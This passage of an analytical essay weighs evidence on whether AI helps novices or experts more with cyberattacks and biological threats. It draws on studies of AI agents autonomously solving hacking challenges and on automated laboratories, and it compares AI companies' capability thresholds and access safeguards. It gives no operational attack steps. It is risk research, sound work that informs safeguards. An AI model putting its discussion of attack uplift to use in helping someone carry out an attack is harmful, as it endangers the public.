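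Another experiment shows that wrong labels can easily mislead people with training. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 people short pieces of decompiled code, some of which had names and types chosen by a specialised AI model. All the participants had some training in reverse engineering, and nine were professionals. The labels did not significantly improve their accuracy or speed overall.

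In one piece of code, the model had attached two sensible labels to the wrong items. Nearly half of the people who saw these labels answered a question about the items incorrectly, while almost everyone who saw the plain code got it right. The people who got it right had checked how the code used each item, and many of the others had believed the labels. Any reader could have made this check from the code on the screen, so many readers miss even errors they could catch.

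More experienced reverse engineers were not significantly more accurate in Yang and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence against Prediction 4, because the analysis did not test whether experience protected people from the misleading labels in particular. Neither experiment clearly supports the prediction.

### Why experts gained so little

Experts made 728 requests to the tool and novices made 789, or about 30 and 33 each, so low use probably doesn't explain why the experts gained little. The number of requests also had no clear relation to performance.

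A ceiling effect is not a convincing explanation either. Experts averaged 5.4 points out of 8 on the server program and 4.2 on the file program, so they had plenty of room to improve. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later rescored the same solutions out of 7 in *Humans vs. Machines*. The ten best performers averaged 6.7 on the server program, close to the maximum, but only 5.5 on the file program, while the 28 people in the middle averaged 4.2 and 3.3. Even someone with a perfect score could have raised their understanding rate by finishing sooner.

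The remaining candidate is the expertise reversal effect. The small average gain among experts is consistent with its milder form, in which guidance only stops helping. But experts with AI were more than twice as fast on four functions that used standard algorithms, and took more than three times as long on two that used custom ones. This doesn't fit the usual explanation, that experts lose time reading what they already know, because AI should then slow them down most on familiar code. One expert also described the summaries as hit or miss but "low effort to read".

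Basque and colleagues think that experts saved time on routine code and spent it on the unusual parts. The models may also have explained those parts poorly, so that experts had to check the explanations. In either case, experts gained little because the models of the time could not help with what they still found difficult. If so, better models could help experts much more, whereas more accurate explanations would help little if the problem was that experts found them redundant.

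An older study without AI also suggests that experts can benefit from clearer code. *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues, 2016) compared a common decompiler with one designed to produce more readable code. The more readable code raised average scores on malware tasks from 38% to 70% among 21 students and from 61% to 85% among nine professional analysts. The students gained more in both percentage points and relative terms, as Prediction 1 would suggest, but the professionals' gain was still large. Only nine of the 17 professionals who started the study finished it, so their average may not be typical.

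Prediction 2, that experts gain nothing from explanations or do worse, gets only partial support. In Basque and colleagues' experiment, experts with AI gained little overall and false leads sometimes slowed them down, but they benefited on standard algorithms. EURECOM compares the result with a METR trial in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Both studies used models that are now out of date.

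### From understanding a program to attacking it

The two programs were small and contained none of the tricks that software makers and malware authors use to disguise code. On larger or disguised programs, experts may have an advantage that short summaries cannot remove, especially since the best performers used AI less on long functions. Professionals can also normally run a program and watch what it does, which would let them check a model's output.

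Participants explained a weakness but did not have to exploit it. An attacker would also need to reach a real target, make the exploit work and avoid detection, so a novice who understands a program as fast as an expert may still be far from able to carry out a successful attack. Faster comprehension also helps defenders analyse malware and repair flaws.

Newer models can do this analysis without a person. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine models, and three of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, analysed both about as well as the ten best people. These three took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The programs' source code was public, so it may have been in the models' training data. If the models can do as well on unfamiliar software, a novice could get an expert-level analysis without learning to read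 the code.

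## Agents that carry out the steps themselves

A novice who gets an expert-level analysis of a program still has to act on it. An agent can do that part too. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, until it finishes or gives up.

Research on teaching is much less relevant when an agent does the whole task, because the user neither studies a solution nor searches for one. The user only has to set a goal, give the agent access to what it needs and notice if it fails. The user may also learn nothing, though that hardly matters to someone who only wants the task done. Tang and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a model's hints helped beginners fix their programs, but the advantage disappeared once the hints stopped.

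Prediction 2, that explanations don't help experts or make them do worse, no longer has a basis when an agent carries out the steps, because nobody has to read them. Prediction 3 also changes, since an agent is limited by what its tools can do rather than by what words can convey. Errors may matter less to novices than Prediction 4 implies, because a failed command usually returns an error message that the agent can respond to by itself.

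A simple calculation is more useful than the teaching research for assessing Prediction 1, that novices gain more than experts. Suppose the agent succeeds alone in a proportion *a* of attempts, and the user can rescue a proportion *r* of the failures. The overall success rate is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. The table uses invented numbers. Novices succeed 5% of the time without AI and can rescue 5% of the agent's failures, while experts succeed 50% of the time without AI and can rescue 70% of the failures.

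| Agent's success rate alone | Novices with agent | Novices' gain | Experts with agent | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 19 points | 76% | 26 points |
| 90% | 91% | 86 points | 97% | 47 points |

Experts gain more points from the weak agent because they can fix most of its failures. The strong agent leaves little to fix, so both groups end up near the same level, and novices gain more because they started lower. The group that benefits more can therefore shift from experts to novices as models improve.

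### RAND's retest

Almost nobody in RAND's original trial finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In results published in June 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. The researchers stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

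No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get similar results, which is plausible given how little the prompts contained. They acknowledge that some people would find installing it daunting, though a chatbot can help with that. But the researchers already knew the exercises, and a novice might not recognise a frozen process or might give up when one occurred.

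In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. Because the agent did not always start from scratch, some of the times and costs may be too low.

A more serious limitation is that the targets, like those in the original trial, had no active defenders. AI may also be improving defence, which a test of attack alone cannot measure. The retest is strong evidence that an agent can replace a novice's missing skill on exercises like these, but it provides little evidence about well-defended networks.

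The university contest that Tang and colleagues studied is more informative about the effect of letting a model act, because the retest also used newer models. They ran four agents on the 17 new challenges that the players faced, using the same Claude models that players could consult through a chat assistant. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. Only 41 of the 95 competitors joined the study, so some of the teams the agent beat may have had less AI help.

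Both the model and the software around it affected the result. With Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four agents solved 12 challenges and the worst solved three. When the best agent used the weakest model, its score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. Tang and colleagues think the strongest agents did well partly because they wrote their own instructions and chose their own tools, so they did not depend on a player's prompts. Poor prompts had been the main obstacle for many human teams.

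### Hack The Box's competition

A much larger comparison seems to favour experts. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, held a three-day contest called *NeuroGrid*. Teams with agents and teams without them competed in separate events but faced the same 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported that output rose by as much as 4.1 times among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

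Hack The Box's own report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, is less clear-cut. It covers 120 teams that used human-supervised agents and 958 human-only teams. The table compares teams of the same rank from each group.

| Teams compared | Challenges solved | Speed per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

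The figure of 4.1 therefore measures speed, based on median solving times, rather than output. For the share of challenges solved, the advantage of having an agent was largest across the whole field and smallest among the top teams, which fits Prediction 1.

However, these are relative gains, and the top teams had less room to improve. If the best human-only teams solved half the challenges (an invented figure), a ratio of 1.7 would mean a gain of about 35 percentage points. The gain across the whole field was probably smaller. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with agents solved 27% and those without solved 16%. If teams that solved none are included, the averages are about 20% and 7%, a gain of 12 or 13 points. Elite teams may therefore have gained more in absolute terms, despite their smaller relative gain.

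The evidence that less skilled teams did worse with agents is about speed. Mitchell reports that lower-performing teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box attributed to limited oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools. The company's briefing omits this figure. It reports that among all teams that solved a challenge, those with agents were 43% faster, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. The sources may differ because one used medians and the other means. The slower times may also include those of weak teams that would not have finished without an agent.

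Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these results because its report recommends training staff in both security and the use of agents, and the company sells that kind of training. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the company chose and presented them.

A bigger problem is that teams chose which event to enter. Entrants in the event with agents included professional developers of security AI, who may have differed greatly from the average human-only team. The winner was an agent built by the security company Alias Robotics. In *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's own account, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that it captured 41 of the contest's 45 flags. Its developers had redesigned it after earlier contests so that it could recover from errors and keep working for days.

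Hack The Box also ranked teams by their contest results rather than their prior skill, so an "elite" team with an agent could have been expert hackers or good software engineers who knew little about security. The top 5% of teams with agents was only six teams, compared with 48 human-only ones. Some human-only teams may also have used AI, which would make the measured advantage too small. The company acknowledges in *MCP Server options for admins*, a notice about contest settings, that some players already use AI models.

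The company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark has the same problem of self-selection. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agent accounts in 54 teams. These accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. Strong teams may have done well because of their agents, or they may have been the first to adopt them, and Hack The Box does not claim to know which.

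### Skill in directing agents

Experts could still benefit more from agents if they are better at directing them. After the university contest, the developers of the best agent let a person guide it on the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two, which would have raised the agent from second place to first. On one of these, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, on a computer without one. Someone experienced in reverse engineering told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program. A novice might have seen that the agent was stuck but would probably not have known what else to try.

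Some of the skill has little to do with security, though. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the entrant 0ca (2025) describes finishing fifth among the teams that used agents, without solving any challenge by hand. Instead, 0ca adapted software to the contest, ran it on six machines at once, changed models when one got stuck, and encouraged agents to try something new when they gave up. Anyone could have sent the encouragement, but the rest took programming skill and money. Experience did not always help, either. Earlier results had led 0ca to expect models to fail on the hard challenges, so 0ca waited until the last day to try the tool that solved two of them.

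Among Tang and colleagues' players, knowing security and knowing how to use AI were also separate skills. Of those with little security knowledge but considerable experience using AI for security problems, 64% achieved middling or high scores. Of those with neither, 85% completed at most one challenge, as did two of the three people who knew a fair amount about security but had little experience with AI. These players were using a chat assistant, and three people are too few for a firm conclusion, but security experts are evidently not always experts at using AI.

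In another student contest, teams could choose how much to leave to the model. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 teams directed a model by hand and solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. The teams that built agents may have been stronger to begin with, since building one takes more engineering skill. But beginners can learn this skill. In a separate class for people with no experience of attacking systems, all 18 teams submitted an agent that met the contest's rules, after five weeks with demonstrations and tutorials.

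RAND's and Hack The Box's results conflict less than they seem to. RAND tested whether an agent could finish a fixed set of exercises, while Hack The Box compared how much different teams solved and how quickly. The challenges differed too. The best human-only team solved all 36 of NeuroGrid's challenges, including three that no team with an agent solved. NeuroGrid's agents also used older models, such as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In terms of the invented example, RAND's exercises had become easy enough for the agent to complete alone, while agents still often failed on NeuroGrid's hardest challenges, where a skilled person could help.

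The range of tasks that need such a person has shrunk quickly. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 described agents that lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Newer models have since beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. If this continues, novices should gain more than experts on a growing share of tasks, because experts will have less to add. Neither RAND nor Hack The Box tested this directly, which would require giving novices and experts the same agent and including some tasks on which it often fails.

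### Automated laboratories

Biology is harder to hand over to agents because a person or machine has to handle the materials. Machines can now do some of this work. At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a group of agents plans it and operates the equipment. *Nature* published a study of the laboratory on 4 November 2026.

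The AutoDNA laboratory divides work among AI agents much as a human team would. According to the Chinese science reporter 江庆龄 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, separate agents search the literature, choose materials, design the procedure, write the code, run the machines and analyse the results, then revise the plan. The laboratory's designers gave the models a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to operate it. Other software tracks the instruments and schedules their work. In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back correctly.

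People still did much of the work. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and restocked supplies. They also dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA removes much of the need for manual skill and for knowing which step comes next, but it still depends on people who can set up the equipment and recognise when something has gone wrong, though the person who requests an experiment does not have to be one of them.

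A system like AutoDNA could in principle make the choices and do the hands-on work that novices failed at when assembling DNA in Hong and colleagues' trial. But the trial's other core tasks involve living cells, and AutoDNA has been demonstrated only on DNA and similar molecules. The AutoDNA study also did not test whether novices could use the system, so it provides no estimate of uplift.

Simpler equipment can also replace some manual skill. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. Nine biologists, working without AI for up to five hours, averaged 20% on the same task. Every model scored higher than the median biologist, and two models had perfect scores in all ten attempts. The biologists had doctorates or similar experience and could program, but they were not required to have used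 this robot before, so some were probably only partly trained in the task.

Liu and colleagues then tried the code on a real robot, using OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini. A human assistant photographed the equipment, told the model what each container held, and passed on any error messages. The model corrected its own code, and all three experiments produced the intended DNA. The assistant needed little expertise to help with the code, much like the user in RAND's retest. But somebody also had to prepare the materials and check the product.

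Larger projects have needed more skilled help. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply. GPT-5 designed experiments and an automated laboratory ran them, which cut the cost by 40% compared with the best previous method. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that, early on, repeats of the same experiment sometimes differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical difference to 17% by adjusting the solutions by hand, a kind of correction that draws on tacit knowledge the model did not supply.

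Customers may not need such knowledge themselves, because they can pay for a laboratory whose staff have it. Béchard reports in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that Ginkgo opened its automated laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, at prices from $39 a run. In the GPT-5 project, Ginkgo's technicians noticed a problem with some of the designs but still ran them, at a slightly larger volume than the model had specified. A novice could benefit from such help without knowing about the problem.

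Noticing failure is harder in biology than in a hacking exercise, where a correct flag proves the attempt worked. An automated laboratory can complete every operation and still produce a result that its users misinterpret. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that had reportedly made dozens of new materials within days. The paper was later corrected after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new. If specialists can misread the output of their own laboratory, a novice who orders an experiment from someone else's could easily do the same.

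## What the results mean for threat models

A trial can measure how much an AI model improves someone's work, but whether that improvement makes an attack more likely depends on the threat model. A threat model describes who might attack, what skills and resources they have, and how they would carry out the attack. A student working alone, a biologist with access to a secure laboratory and a government weapons programme lack different things, so the same AI model would help them to different degrees.

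*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk from each kind of attack into four factors: how many people attempt it, how often each person tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt does. Uplift trials mostly measure the chance of success, and usually for only part of an attack. They provide little evidence about the other three factors.

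### Crossing the success threshold

The group that gains most from AI does not always add most to the risk. Suppose a person needs a skill of 80, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, to complete a whole harmful task.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Able to complete the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 50 | 40 | No |
| Partly trained person | 70 | 85 | 15 | Only with AI |
| Expert | 90 | 92 | 2 | With or without AI |

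The novice gains the most by far but still can't complete the task, and the expert could already do it. Only the partly trained person becomes able to cause harm, despite gaining less than half as much as the novice. A trial of only novices and experts would strongly support Prediction 1, that novices gain more, but would leave out the partly trained person, who matters most to the threat model.

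The novice's gain could still matter later. A better model that added another 30 points would take the novice to the threshold of 80, and there are far more novices than partly trained people. If novices with AI average 50 and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 2% of them already score above 80. The expert's two extra points could also matter if a more destructive project needed a skill of 91.

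### How gains multiply across steps

Most attacks take several steps, all of which have to succeed. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. That is a 1.4-fold increase at each step but a more than fivefold increase for the whole attack, so a trial of a single step can greatly understate AI's effect.

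This calculation assumes that AI helps at every step. If it helps with four of the steps but the fifth needs practised skill and stays at 1%, the overall chance rises nearly fourfold, from 0.06% to 0.24%, but is still very low.

Real steps are not independent, mainly because the same person often carries out all of them. Someone careful at one step will probably be careful at the next. Suppose half of the people attempting the project have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of people finish all five steps, rather than the 3% expected if the steps were independent, and nearly all of them come from the stronger half.

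The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows the same pattern. Multiplying the success rates for its three core tasks predicts that 2.0% of participants with AI and 1.2% of those without it would complete all three. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did. Only nine people completed all three, so these percentages are imprecise, but participants who succeeded at one task were clearly more likely to succeed at another.

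One mistake can also affect several steps. A person who chooses the wrong material early on may carry out every later step perfectly and still fail. An error in how a model interprets the project may lead to bad advice at several steps. Repeated attempts, however, improve the chance of success because people can learn from failure.

Multiplying the figures is still correct if each one is the chance of success among people who completed the earlier steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study that used a similar approach. In the study, 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists judged each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, then judged the whole plan separately.

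These overall judgements varied greatly with the specialist's background. Technical specialists gave biological plans written with AI an average 7% chance of a successful release, while specialists in terrorism and security gave them about 25%. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite a database in which 23 of 89 past biological plots (26%) led to the use of an agent, and none caused 100 or more casualties. A plan that leads to a release may therefore still be far from causing a catastrophe.

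### Experts first or novices first?

Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether to watch novices or experts. One side argues that experts will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. On this view, the warning from novice trials comes too late, because by the time a trial shows that complete novices can finish a dangerous project, people with more training may have been able to do so for years.

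Past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were probably the work of a senior biodefence researcher.

The other side points out that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale, there are 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Malicious novices would outnumber malicious experts by 1,500 to 1, so an expert's attempt would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to produce equal numbers of successful attacks.

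Before AI, novices and experts could easily have posed similar total risks. Suppose the expected number of attempts is 300 for novices and 0.2 for experts. If novices succeed 0.02% of the time and experts 30%, each group produces an expected 0.06 successes. But AI can increase the novices' total much more. Raising their success rate to 0.2% would increase their expected successes to 0.6, while making every expert attempt succeed would increase the experts' total only to 0.2. This is the strongest reason to worry about novices even if each of them remains very unlikely to succeed.

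The calculation depends on several uncertain assumptions. If a novice's chance of success is effectively zero, it doesn't matter how many novices there are. Experts may do more harm when they succeed. If an expert's attack killed 100 times as many people as a novice's, an expert would need only 15 times a novice's chance of success for the two groups to cause equal expected deaths. Experts may also have access to a laboratory and pathogens, which a model cannot give to a novice. Nobody knows whether malice is equally common in both groups.

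Splitting the population into experts and novices also leaves out people with some training. At current rates, US universities award about 2.6 million degrees in the biological sciences over 20 years. If one in a million of these graduates were malicious, that would be two or three people, about 13 times as many as among people with doctorates. They would carry out as many successful attacks as novices if their attempts were only about 115 times as likely to succeed. If AI brings many of these graduates to the success threshold while novices remain far below it, the graduates could become the largest source of risk.

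The historical cases do not settle the dispute. Plots by unskilled people are more likely to fail early and be forgotten, so the best-known attackers will tend to be skilled. The cases also come from a time when nobody could ask an AI model for help. They do show that malicious experts exist, which is a reason not to treat 0.2 as zero.

Expert trials should give an earlier warning than novice trials as long as models mainly explain and advise, but the lead time may be much shorter when agents do the work. About five months after its hacking trial ended, RAND reported that an agent could finish the exercises that almost no novice had finished.

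### A model of attackers and steps

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a mathematical model to examine who would most likely be responsible for a biological attack or accident. They assumed that many actors have little power and very few have a great deal. In the model, an actor must complete every step, and the chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak actors, rising steeply as power increases, and then leveling off.

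They found that the person or group responsible would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. A simplified version with two groups shows why. Suppose that experts have a 90% chance at each step and novices a 20% chance, and take the 0.2 malicious experts and 300 malicious novices from the earlier example. If each makes one attempt, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

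| Steps | Expert's chance of finishing | Novice's chance of finishing | Successes by experts | Successes by novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 0.0003% | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.16% | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% | 0.15 | 2.4 |

When a task has eight steps, nearly all the risk comes from experts. With five steps, the two groups contribute about equally, and with three, nearly all the risk comes from novices. An agent or automated laboratory that reliably completes a step effectively removes it from the task. This helps novices much more than experts, who would probably have completed the step anyway.

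If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one step, finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread outside the laboratory, makes a global biological catastrophe impossible for anyone without large resources. The organism's spread depends mostly on the people, animals and environment it meets, so nobody can calculate it from the design alone. Even a very capable AI model could not supply the answer, because the necessary data do not exist.

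Montague estimates, from theory rather than measurements, that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones. The paper therefore recommends that governments look for large, hidden research programmes instead of restricting many people's access to biotechnology. It also says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that weak actors make up most of the danger, but their abstract reports that this is true in their model only when there are few enough steps.

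Montague's argument is more convincing for new organisms than for known ones, whose spread scientists have already observed. Montague considers known diseases less dangerous because doctors understand them and may have vaccines. That might prevent a global catastrophe, but an attack could still kill thousands of people. The argument is a good reason to use separate threat models for known and new threats, as some AI companies do.

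Sometimes the right unit of analysis is a group or a state rather than an individual. Chan and colleagues point out that organised groups can turn better information into practical ability more easily than someone working alone, because they can pool skills and equipment. A group needs only one competent person for each step. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less relative to their existing ability, because they already have specialists, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with a state's laboratories and data.

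### Why computer security is different

Someone attacking computers can often try again with little effort. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 poorly protected targets, with a 0.5% chance of success against each. The expected number of successes is 5. Doubling the chance of success with AI would raise that number to 10, while using AI to make ten times as many attempts would raise it to 50. In biology, a failed attempt may waste months of work and attract police attention, so attackers usually make far fewer attempts.

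Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from small criminal operations to attacks on infrastructure. In seven of them, the AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated total harm. No single one of the four risk factors accounted for most of the increase, and neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

These figures are estimates rather than observations. Nine security experts supplied them for one of the models, and AI systems playing the role of experts produced most of the others. The human experts disagreed most about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The results do show that novices may gain more than experts in one exercise without causing most of the additional harm.

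### Which attackers the companies' thresholds cover

The largest AI companies base their safeguards on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra precautions. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its lower threshold High and its upper one Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical level for severe harm and, since April, a tracked level for less serious harm. The table compares their thresholds for biological and chemical threats. Google DeepMind's also cover radiological and nuclear threats.

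| Threshold | Who would benefit | What the model would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams | Do work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat |
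| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or anyone with suitable automated equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | People or groups with low to medium resources | Carry out an attack that does significant but not severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, critical | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

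Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. OpenAI's Critical threshold could cover a very different attacker, a lone specialist. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by resources rather than skill, so its thresholds could apply equally to a novice and a virologist if neither had much money.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds may not cover a model that can help people with doctorates make a known weapon but can't yet help people with basic training. Such a model would fall below the lower threshold because its users are too skilled, and below the upper one because the weapon is not new. If experts do benefit first, this kind of model is the main concern. The companies could cover it by defining the lower threshold by the harm a model makes possible, whatever the user's training.

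The lower thresholds also don't specify how many people a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version, points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI's High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 2.6 million biology graduates, 0.01% is 260 people. A developer that looked only at the average score in a small trial could easily miss a group of that size.

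Google DeepMind's distinction between significant and severe harm is similarly vague. A commentary from the research organisation GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the earlier warning but criticises the company for not explaining where one level ends and the other begins. OpenAI defines severe harm more specifically, as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

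The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the company must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires a review of the remaining risk before an external release. Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that its models had not reached that point (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

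OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but these do not name a type of attacker. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

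A threshold for autonomous attacks can reasonably leave out the attacker, because their skill matters much less when an agent carries out the whole attack. But it still matters who can use the agent, how often they can run it and which targets they choose.

### Less detailed answers

A developer could make a model give general answers to sensitive questions and leave out the steps. If stepwise explanations mainly help novices, this should reduce misuse without making the model much less useful to specialists, who can fill in the details themselves.

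The evidence for this option is weak. AI also improved the work of trained biologists and radiologists, so specialists working on unfamiliar problems might lose useful help. Short answers can help novices too, as they seem to have done in the reverse-engineering experiment.

Partly trained people present a more serious problem. In the invented example, the person with a skill of 70 needs only 10 more points to reach the threshold. That person may need help with one decision rather than a full procedure, and a brief answer could provide it. Removing detail would then hold back the novice, who would have failed anyway, more than the person most likely to become dangerous. People can also get around the missing detail by asking follow-up questions or using an agent that carries out the steps without explaining them.

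Omitting detail is more useful when no ordinary user needs the answer and the answer would remove a major obstacle to an attack. Even then, omitting detail achieves less if another public model gives the same help with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind explicitly allows for this when it assesses risk. That is realistic, but if every company reasons this way, the others may weaken their safeguards to match the least careful one.

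### Access for verified experts

AI companies could also restrict sensitive help for the public and give fuller access to specialists whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic already allows trusted users exemptions from some of the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. Its public policy history includes a 2024 plan to assess outside partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work (Anthropic, 2026).

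Google has similar arrangements. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers access to Google DeepMind's latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios reports that Google treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a low-risk restricted release. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may skip the usual assessment of critical capabilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible managers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

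This option keeps most of the benefits for research while excluding nearly all malicious novices. If a company verified 10,000 biologists and one person in a million was malicious, there would be about a 1% chance that the group included one. The true chance could be higher, because a malicious expert would have a strong reason to apply.

Verification confirms someone's identity and job, but not their intentions. The person believed to have sent the anthrax letters would have passed most checks. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring, making the model's safeguards less effective. An expert with bad intentions is also more likely than a novice to have the skill and equipment to use the help. Companies should therefore grant access only for a particular project, log its use, and review unusual requests, rather than give unlimited use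 to anyone with a doctorate.

Verified access still seems better than giving everyone less detailed answers. It keeps novices and partly trained people who have not been verified from getting the most dangerous help, including short answers and the use of agents, while legitimate researchers can still do their work. Both measures protect the public much less if people can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

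### Testing partly trained people

Better trials would help companies decide when to introduce these restrictions. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. The most urgent trials are those with people who have relevant degrees but have never done the particular task, because they are probably closest to the threshold.

Gupta and colleagues chose to test people with a little training. For the biological plans, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have a degree or minor in the life sciences. The researchers excluded people with no training because they could not put a model's advice into practice. People with more training were also excluded, because they could already plan or carry out an attack and the companies' safety rules are mainly about newly capable attackers.

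The upper limit is hard to defend. Many people with biology degrees could not carry out an attack unaided, and they fit Anthropic's example of a basic technical background. The study would have excluded many of the people who might move from 70 to 85 on the invented scale. Participants were also far enough below the threshold that a small improvement would probably not take them across it.

The study found no material uplift for biological plans, but its definition of material uplift could miss an important change. The definition required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written with AI from the start and for plans revised with AI later. On a probability scale, that is 10 percentage points, so an increase from 1% to 6% would not count, although it would make success six times as likely.

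Technical specialists gave the biological plans written or revised with AI an average 7% chance of successful release and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. Even if the plans written without AI had scored zero, the differences on these two ratings would have been too small to meet the standard. Ratings of accuracy, completeness and individual stages could have met it, so the negative result is still some evidence against a large uplift.

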